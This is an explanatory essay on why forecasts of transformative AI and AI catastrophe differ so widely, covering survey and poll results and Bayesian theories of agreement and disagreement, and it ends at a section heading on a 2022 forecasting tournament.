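# Why opinions about transformative AI do not converge: shared evidence, intuitions about what is reasonable, and historical analogies

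## What people disagree about, and by how much

Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that could do most of the world's research and office work would probably qualify. Computer scientists, economists and professional forecasters disagree about whether such AI is coming, how soon, and how dangerous it would be. Many of them still disagree after reading the same arguments and looking at the same evidence.

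*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 participants from opposite ends of the debate. The worried participants put the chance that by 2100 AI will cause an *existential catastrophe* (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 20%. The sceptical participants put it at 0.12%, less than 1/160 of that.

Expected dates vary widely too. In spring 2026 the median expert on a large standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, around 2050. Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years. The two groups answered different questions, and "AGI-like" may be a looser standard than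 the panel's, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Numbers like 20% and 0.12% are credences, the probabilities people assign to claims. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. People who work on AI call their credence in disaster "p(doom)". As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions, there is no scientific way to determine this figure, so a p(doom) is a person's judgement rather than a measurement.

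Odds express a probability as a ratio, the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, so the odds of the two camps of 2023 differed by a factor of roughly 200. Odds are the better scale for small probabilities. Going from 0.12% to 1.2% adds only about one percentage point, but it multiplies the odds by about ten and takes as much evidence as going from 10% to a little over 50%.

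A prior is a person's credence before seeing a given piece of evidence. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 2% chance of having some disease before the blood test comes back, the doctor's prior is 2%. That figure may have come from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of past cases. In this example, two in every hundred past patients with the same complaint had the disease. With AI, it is much less obvious which past cases belong in the set.

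Most published estimates come from superforecasters and domain experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions on short-range questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. A domain expert is someone who knows the subject, whatever their forecasting record, such as a machine learning professor who has never entered a forecasting tournament.

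### Four questions in one

Arguments about AI often mix up how fast its capabilities will advance, what capable AI would do to the economy, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and when any of this would happen. A person can be radical on one of these questions and conservative on another. An economist might expect AI to match skilled professionals at most desk work within five years but still forecast fairly ordinary growth, because firms reorganise slowly and because construction and regulation limit how fast much of the rest of the economy can change. Growth forecasts vary widely for reasons like these. A safety researcher might not expect the same capabilities until the 2060s but still put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, because they think nobody will know how to control such systems whenever they arrive.

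Even the question of when AGI will arrive is hard to pin down. The standing panel mentioned above is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. For the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists then estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

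*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving. Assuming it does arrive, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting this as "experts say 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, because 50% is 62.5% of 80%. This estimate is rough, since the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

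The same wave included a question on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Levels 9 and 10 come closest to transformative AI. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. Both groups had raised their estimates since 2025.

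A single scale from "sceptic" to "believer" fits the panel's three groups badly, as a comparison across several questions shows. The row on software tasks uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The harm in the third row is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

| LEAP question, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
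|---|---|---|---|
| Median year by which AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Mean expected level on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters expected faster progress on software than the experts did and thought a serious accident or attack more likely. They were the most optimistic about AI overall. The sceptics in the 2023 project, who thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe barely possible, were also mainly superforecasters. The two exercises were separate and three years apart, but these views are compatible, because a person can expect AI to advance quickly, cause real damage and do more good than harm, and still doubt that it will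 end civilisation. Members of the public expected the least capability and the least harm from AI, and liked the prospect least.

Forecasts of how fast AI will progress may already be too slow. In late April 2026, experts and members of the public forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

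### Forecasts of catastrophe

The LEAP panel started in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. They gave estimates for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

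According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow world, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid world. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold.

These forecasts are all conditional, so the 10% is not the experts' estimate of the overall risk. A person's overall figure depends on how likely they find each scenario. Someone who accepted the panel's medians, gave rapid progress a one in four chance and ignored anything between the two scenarios would arrive at 4% by 2100. The figures are also not directly comparable with those from the 2023 project, which covered a different event. The death of a tenth of humanity is usually less severe than extinction or permanent collapse, so estimates for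 it should be higher. Yet the median expert's 10%, in the more dangerous scenario, is half what the worried participants of 2023 gave for the worse event, and more than 80 times what the sceptics gave.

The institute also collected forecasts of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 15% chance by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach a tenth of the population, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

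Experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities for the smaller harm event in the table, 62% and 70%, while the public was the outlier with a lower estimate. Experts and superforecasters thought that if the event does happen, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

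Changing the definition of "catastrophe" can move estimates by a factor of ten or more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (the Delphi study) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The LEAP expert's estimate for 2030 is 0.08% to 1%. The Delphi study's definition of "catastrophic" covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and one very bad software failure could cause losses that large. LEAP's smaller harm event has the same financial threshold. The median expert gives it a 62% chance, and multiplying that by the one-in-four chance of an early date gives roughly 15% by 2031, which is in the same region as the higher estimates.

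### What the American public thinks

Polls from late 2026 show public unease about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center ran from 24 to 28 September. The Center is a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent said AI is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace about right, and 8% thought it too slow.

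Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked people, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When they had to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more about autonomous AI agents. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

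The combined 73% is the share of people who are concerned, which doesn't tell us how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% may reasonably be very concerned, while someone who thinks it is 20% but far off may not be. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from the answer that most Americans believe there is a risk. That follows, but the risk they have in mind could be almost any size.

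Roser's comparison of five surveys helps show how much wording matters. All five used probability samples, in which pollsters pick respondents at random instead of letting people volunteer. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good. The share of optimists was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's survey as in Pew's, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

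The public is pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of 3,488 adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes LEAP forecasts for a world of rapid progress, which include a ten-year increase in life expectancy. For the same kind of world, the median expert gave a 10% chance of mass death by 2100.

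The best recent source on how likely lay people think human extinction is covers extinction from any cause, not just AI. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run between July 2022 and March 2024, four with American participants (185, 251, 1,000 and 568 people) and one with 143 people in China. The median American in the two US surveys put the chance of extinction within the next 100 years at 5%. The median Chinese participant put the chance of extinction this century at 15%, though the difference was not statistically significant. About three quarters of the participants in each survey said 1% or more. A minority gave very large numbers, so the averages were much higher than the medians (20.1% against 5% in the first US survey).

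These estimates are close to the 6% median that Coleman and colleagues cite from an earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. This does not show that the public and the specialists agree, because lay estimates change easily. In one experiment, half of the participants took a 10 to 15 minute lesson on expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. The lesson was meant to make them take unlikely disasters more seriously, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, against 12% in the group that had no lesson. Learning to calculate expected value gives people no new information about risks such as asteroids or engineered viruses. Answers also depend on the format of the question. In an older study that asked people when extinction would come, only 3.1% named a time within 100 years.

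People's estimates also did not seem to determine what they wanted done. Participants in the first US survey said extinction would have to be 30% likely, at the median, before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. In another experiment, first asking about a risk to a single city of a million people lowered that threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but participants' ranking of extinction against healthcare or education did not change detectably. Coleman and colleagues recruited their American participants through Prolific, an opt-in online platform, and Roser excluded opt-in samples from the comparison of polls because they can mislead badly. This problem affects the experiments less than the medians, because the experiments compare groups drawn from the same pool.

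### Why lasting disagreement is a puzzle

The gap between specialists and practised forecasters is harder to explain than wide disagreement among people who have spent ten minutes on a question. Suppose a careful person learns that someone equally careful, who has read the same material, puts the odds of disaster two hundred times higher. The disagreement is itself evidence that at least one of them has probably made a mistake or missed something, and neither can assume it is the other. Both therefore have reason to revise their estimates and to keep talking until they find the source of the disagreement. If they talk for months and barely change their estimates, they may have failed to share what they know, or each may privately trust their own judgement more. Their priors may also have been too far apart for the shared evidence to produce agreement, in which case more talk would not help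 much.

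## When exchanging information should produce agreement

Whether more discussion should close a gap like that depends on conditions that the game theorist Robert Aumann identified. His *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Bayesians revise their credences exactly as probability theory requires, and a posterior is a credence after some evidence has arrived. The two people can have seen completely different evidence, and neither has to tell the other what it was.

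People do go on disagreeing after hearing each other's credences, so the theorem is most useful for diagnosing disagreement. If two people know each other's credences and still disagree, at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed. A failure caused by stubbornness or bad faith would be embarrassing, but one caused by different starting points might not be.

### How a credence works as evidence

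Suppose Alice and Bob both start with 50% credence that a new AI training method will work. Each privately runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the two tests err independently. Alice gets a positive result and Bob a negative one.

The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A positive result has a ratio of 80% to 20%, or 4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Alice's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. Bob's negative result has a ratio of 1/4, so his odds go to 1:4, or 20%.

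Then they tell each other their credences. Bob can see that only a positive result could have put Alice at 80%, so he multiplies his own odds by 4 and gets 1:1. Alice reasons the same way about Bob. Both end at 50% without mentioning their test results.

The result is the midpoint of their two estimates only because of the numbers in this example. If both had got positive results, both would have announced 80%, and each should then have moved to odds of 16:1, about 94%, even though they already agreed. If Bob's test had been 90% accurate, his negative result would have put him at 10%, and they would have agreed on odds of 4:9, about 31%, instead of the midpoint of 45%.

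Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Alice tosses it once and gets heads, so her credence in heads on the next toss is 2/3. Bob tosses it once and gets tails, so his is 1/3. After exchanging credences, each can infer that the tosses came up one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that neither knows how many tosses the other made. Alice's 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads and a tail, and Bob can't tell which. He should still revise his credence, but how far depends on how much evidence he thinks she has, and they may need several rounds to agree. A p(doom) given without its evidence has the same problem, since 20% could come from ten years of study or from an afternoon.

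### Common knowledge and the length of the conversation

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who watch something happen together, and see each other watching, have common knowledge of it. Aumann's result requires that the two people's credences be common knowledge, so it isn't enough for each to know the other's. Aumann gave a small counterexample, which is easier to follow with cards.

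A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random, and Alice and Bob each assess the claim that it is the 1 or the 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Alice's credence in the claim is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice can work out Bob's credence because she knows the card is not the 4. Bob can work out Alice's because hers is 1/2 whatever the card. But as far as Bob knows, the card might be the 3, and then Alice would be unsure whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. Their credences therefore aren't common knowledge, so they can differ.

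Once Alice and Bob start exchanging estimates, they come to agree, even though Alice never changes hers. Alice announces 1/2, from which Bob learns nothing. Bob announces 1/3. If the card were the 3, Alice would now know it and would drop to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Bob learns that the card is not the 3. That leaves the 1 and the 2, and he moves to 1/2.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possible worlds that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the real one. Alice's information divides this set into pieces, and because her credence is common knowledge, it has the same value, p, in every piece. Her average credence over the whole set is therefore also p. The same reasoning gives q for Bob. With a common prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so p and q are equal. This last step fails if the priors differ. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree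 to Disagree*, points out that the proof also needs conditions that Aumann's wording leaves out, including that both people commonly know the common prior and commonly know that each of them updates on it in the standard way.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that conversations like the one about the cards always end in agreement, provided that each person's information can take only finitely many forms. They also showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 rounds and then agree in round n, so a debate with no visible movement could in principle be making progress. But such cases are contrived, and they also proved that for almost all priors, a single step takes the two people to the credence they would have reached by pooling all their evidence. So we should not expect Bayesians with a common prior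 to stay at a standstill for months.

Agreement reached by announcing credences can still be worse than agreement reached by sharing evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the numbers match. Both put the chance of a match at 1/6 before and after rolling, so they already agree and learn nothing by exchanging credences. If one of them says "I rolled a six", the other knows whether the numbers match. If the dice are very slightly uneven, each roll leads to a slightly different credence, so announcing the credence reveals the roll, but only to a listener who can tell 16.9% from 17.0%. Forecasters who round to the nearest five per cent lose that sort of information, so it makes more sense for them to exchange reasons.

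*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two people with a common prior can come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Getting within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes on the order of a thousand messages. The messages can be as short as two bits, and the number needed doesn't depend on how much the two people know. Aaronson had expected instead that honest, rational people might disagree simply because they lacked the time to tell each other everything.

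This removes one excuse for disagreement but leaves others. The bound concerns the gap in percentage points, which is a poor measure of disagreement about small probabilities. Reaching agreement also takes far more computation than communication. Aaronson devised a procedure by which people with limited computing power could imitate ideal Bayesians, but the computation required grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which Aaronson concedes is impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a computer science paper on such conversations, extends bounds of the same kind to agreement about several quantities at once.

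People who agree can also both be wrong. Aaronson deliberately left aside whether the agreed figure matches reality, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when it does, at least approximately. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines two agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best. On problems that need a lot of communication, the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially with the amount needed.

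### People who start from different priors

The common prior is the condition most in dispute. Aumann attributed the case for it to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann noticed that his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. He also observed that reconciling credences makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences are innate. If Bob knows that Alice's 20% comes from her prior rather than from evidence, it gives him no reason to change his own credence.

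Shared evidence still moves both of them, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows by how much. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

If Alice and Bob agree on the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, they add the same amount to their log-odds, so the difference between their log-odds stays the same however much evidence arrives.

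The odds given by the two camps in the 2023 project differed by a factor of about 208. The table shows how new evidence would change their estimates if both camps accepted it fully and agreed on its strength.

| Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/208 (against catastrophe) | 0.0006% | 0.12% | 0.1 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
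| 58 | 6.5% | 94% | 87 |
| 208 | 20% | 98% | 78 |
| 43,300 | 98% | 99.99% | 2 |

Evidence strong enough to raise the sceptics' probability to 20% raises the concerned camp's to about 98%. Along the way, the gap between them more than quadruples in percentage points. The percentages alone would suggest that the camps are polarising, even though both are responding to the evidence in exactly the same way.

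*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) traces the standard argument for agreement to the statistician Leonard Savage. A Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative, so two people who see the same evidence will end up agreeing, however far apart they started. This need not take very long. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, would be enough to move both camps to the bottom row of the table. With an existential catastrophe, it is hard to find ten independent pieces that both camps regard as evidence, because nobody can observe the event repeatedly and learn from it.

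Savage's result also depends on people agreeing about what the evidence could mean, and convergence is much less likely when they don't. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) considers two people with randomly drawn priors who watch the same endless sequence of zeros and ones and try to predict the next digit. Under a very permissive definition of "randomly", the chance that they will come to agree is zero. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2009) modelled people with different priors and private information who keep talking until everyone's beliefs are public, and found that they can still disagree.

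### People who read the same evidence differently

Now suppose Alice and Bob both start with 50% credence that transformative AI will arrive within a decade, and both see AI models beat expectations on some benchmark four times. Alice thinks each such surprise is three times as likely if transformative AI is close as if it is not. Bob thinks the surprises are equally likely either way, because developers train their models with benchmarks in mind. Afterwards, Alice's odds are 81:1, or about 99%, and Bob is still at 50%.

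Alice and Bob agree on every fact, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Small differences in how they interpret each surprise compound quickly. If Bob had allowed a likelihood ratio of just 1.5 to 1 for each one, he would be at about 84%. Alice's figure, in turn, depends on treating the four surprises as independent. If they all came from a single cause, such as one increase in computing power, they might be worth little more than one surprise, which would put her at about 75%. Since each already knows the scores and the other's credence, it would be more useful for them to discuss why benchmarks should or shouldn't track the arrival of transformative AI.

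Strictly speaking, people who interpret the same evidence differently have different priors. A complete prior assigns a probability to every combination of hypothesis and evidence, so, as Aaronson observes, two people with a common prior would also agree about how to weigh evidence and how to interpret an ambiguous sentence. In practice, two people can give a hypothesis the same probability without knowing that the rest of their priors differ widely.

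A tiny doubt about what the evidence means can be enough to stop people from ever agreeing. Acemoglu and colleagues proved this with a model that applies to the benchmark example. In an illustrative case, Alice expects 70% of benchmark results to beat expectations if transformative AI is close and 30% if it isn't, while Bob expects 72% and 28%. Each allows a margin of half a percentage point either way, and a minute chance that benchmark results are uninformative. Over the years the share settles at 70%. Alice becomes sure that transformative AI is close. Bob sees a figure just outside the range he predicted, concludes that benchmark results are uninformative, and goes back to his prior.

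With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, the credences of the two people in this model always end up at least 1/3 apart. Each may feel nearly certain in advance that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. A few dozen results are too few to distinguish 70% from 72%, so the two credences come close together. They separate once there are enough results to tell the figures apart. A long period of growing agreement therefore does not guarantee agreement later.

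A sensible Bob would surely accept 70% as close enough to 72%, and the mathematics supports this for some kinds of doubt. In the main example that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, agreement survives if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off quickly, as in a bell curve, but is fragile if it falls off slowly. So the theorem shows that even a tiny amount of uncertainty can cause lasting disagreement, but not that it always will.

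Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the more general mechanism with a university president who is considering a professor for promotion and has heard that a certain journal prints only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would be impressive and five more so, but 2,000 would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective. People may treat AI benchmarks similarly. A few broken records suggest rapid progress, but hundreds, with no corresponding change in the economy, might make a reasonable person wonder what the benchmarks measure. In the model, the two people do come to agree about how often future signals will appear. Likewise, Alice and Bob could make identical forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether transformative AI is close.

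Sometimes the same evidence should push people in opposite directions, though psychologists long treated such divergence as a clear sign of irrationality. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Because they disagree about who is playing white, one concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is.

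Jern and colleagues' main case is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Jern and colleagues built a model in which this is the correct response. In it, a supporter has a credence of 80% that the death penalty deters crime and thinks it 80% likely that the experts believe the opposite. If the expert consensus is right, each study reaches the true answer 90% of the time. If it is wrong, the researchers' bias makes either result equally likely. Two contradictory studies are then evidence that the consensus is wrong, because the chance of such a pair, in a given order, is 25% if it is wrong and 9% if it is right. Since the supporter expects the consensus to be against deterrence, the studies raise the supporter's credence from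 80% to about 88%. An opponent with the mirror-image beliefs goes from 20% to about 12%. Both would still respond to evidence against their views, since two studies that both found no deterrent effect would have cut the supporter's credence to about 54%.

An AI incident that developers detect and contain could split people in the same way. In a 1991 study that Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each side became more certain of its position. People who expect breakdowns even in a safe industry see containment as evidence that the safeguards work, while people who think a safe industry wouldn't have such breakdowns see a near miss. These interpretations depend on prior beliefs about what a safe technology looks like, so a description of the incident can't settle which is right.

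To test whether people reason like this, Jern and colleagues gave 417 participants a diagnosis task. Participants learned how common four diseases were, said which of two classes of disease a patient probably had, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, a Bayesian would dismiss the result naming a rare disease and become more confident. When reminded that both tests couldn't be accurate, 43% of participants became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without the reminder, the most common response (40%) was to become less confident. In a condition where a Bayesian would become less confident, most participants did. Prior beliefs therefore affected which way people moved, roughly as the theory predicts, but many moved the wrong way. Jern and colleagues don't claim that their models explain what participants in the older studies were thinking.

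Bayesians can polarise, but they can't expect their own credence to move in a particular direction on average. Their current credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, because anyone who expects evidence to raise their credence on average should raise it now. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarisation is therefore irrational on standard assumptions, even if people's background beliefs differ in the ways Jern and colleagues describe. Dorst rejects those assumptions and argues that people who predictably polarise may be reasoning well.

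### Whether lasting disagreement is honest

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, accept that rationality may permit some differences in priors but still think most disagreement is dishonest. By "dishonest" they mean that people break standards of reasoning they hold others to, usually through self-deception, not that they lie. They define an honest disagreement as one in which people respect each other's abilities and take each stated opinion as the speaker's best estimate of the truth.

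Their argument begins with John and Mary, who hear a noise, look out of different windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to give her impression more weight just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give her impression more weight. If they aren't sure who has better eyesight, they can pool what they know about that too.

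Cowen and Hanson then consider the obvious explanations for why John and Mary still disagree. They may have misheard each other, but if the chance of this is small, their disagreement should be small too. They may be biased, but people can correct for bias in their own first impressions, as a chief executive does with reports from unreliable subordinates. They may be bad at logic, or have limited time to think. Economists have proved versions of Aumann's result that cover each of these cases. Only the assumption of a common prior makes a big difference.

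Ordinary conversation fails a test that follows from the theory. If John and Mary are rational and share a prior, Mary's best guess at John's next estimate must be the estimate she has just given. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a polite increase to 10% or 15%. By the same rule, a forecaster who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% should expect a sceptic at 0.12% to reply with 20% on average, which hardly anyone who has argued about AI would expect.

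Cowen and Hanson think the best explanation for persistent disagreement is that people have a prior belief that they reason better than others do. They cite surveys in which 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. People object to such self-flattery in others, so they break their own rules if they rely on it themselves.

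This is a convincing general account of human vanity, but as a diagnosis of the dispute about AI it goes further than the evidence. If Alice can predict that Bob's estimate will stay below hers, then they lack a common prior or someone isn't updating properly, but her prediction doesn't show which. Different priors would produce the same pattern between two perfectly honest people who had no special regard for themselves.

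Aaronson reached a similar view after showing that the amount of communication needed to reach agreement doesn't explain disagreement well. He calls the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided" as a way to explain where disagreements come from. Five-year-olds at Sunday school are getting a prior for the first time, not updating a shared prior over all possible religions. Nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience predicts that people would share a prior, and it is hard to say what would determine its contents.

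*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that Bayesians who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose Alice thinks she worries about AI because of the friends she made at university, and that Bob doesn't because he made different friends. Unless she believes her friends were a better guide to the truth than his, Hanson argues, she has no basis for thinking that beliefs built on her prior are more accurate. Aaronson answers that working out what she would believe with Bob's prior is very different from adopting it. But he denies that all priors are equally rational.

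Hanson's argument is strong here because many people in the AI debate can say quite accurately how they came to their starting views, often through a profession or a circle of friends. Unless they can explain why their prior came from a better source, they have a reason to hold it less tightly, though they need not go all the way to the other side's figure. Aumann suggested one such explanation in 1976, which is that people may suspect each other of systematic errors of judgement. The argument is then about whose judgement is more reliable, and people also disagree about whether to defer to an apparent equal.

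A fairer check on honesty, which works for any prior, is whether people expect their own credence to move in a particular direction. A sceptic who privately expects to be more worried in a year, or a worried person who expects to calm down, should change their credence today. Raising an estimate once does not show that someone fails this check, since the evidence may have surprised them. But someone who has raised it five times in a row and expects to do so again can't explain the next increase that way.

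### Whether one number is enough

All of these results represent a person's view of a claim as a single probability. The economist Gilboa (2014) argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that rationality doesn't require this. Lohn (2026) makes a more practical case about AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Lohn thinks some of the disagreement comes from forcing two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance, into one figure.

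Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, of which one has a star and two are blank. You know that one face in six has a star, and Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief that the next roll will show a star. Up to four faces could have stars, since two are blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen. If you had seen all six faces, the three numbers would be the same, so the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know about the die.

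An expert's view then becomes a triplet of numbers that add up to one, representing certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The paper applies this to a pair of estimates close to those above, 0.1% from a sceptical group and 25% from a concerned one. The triplet (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) gives 0.1%, and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) gives 25%. With these triplets, the groups would see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown.

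This shows only that such a pattern could lie behind the numbers. Neither group supplied triplets, and Lohn infers from their written arguments that their Beliefs probably do differ. The conversion is also open to challenge, because dividing by the sum of the first two numbers can put a person with almost no evidence either way at 25%. A Bayesian would fill the gap with a prior, and a sceptic whose prior comes from the rarity of past extinctions would use a much lower number, so the dispute about priors continues over how to treat the ignorance in Lohn's triplets.

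Combining experts' opinions is even harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. Separate methods exist for experts who have read the same articles, as most people in the AI debate have, because treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice.

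A simpler alternative is to let each person give a range. Cowen and Hanson mention a version of the agreement results in which beliefs are sets of probabilities, and two people disagree only if their sets don't overlap. A sceptic who considers anything from 0.01% to 3% reasonable and a worried person who would accept anything from 2% to 40% don't disagree in this sense, although their central estimates might be far apart. But a wide enough range is compatible with almost anything, so the person who gives it can avoid ever being wrong. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk.

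## What happened when forecasters tried to persuade one another

The agreement theorems describe ideal reasoners. To see how real people behave, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together participants with very different views of AI risk in 2022 and again in 2023. It gave them months to talk and paid them for taking part or for doing well, but their estimates barely changed.

### The tournament of 2022

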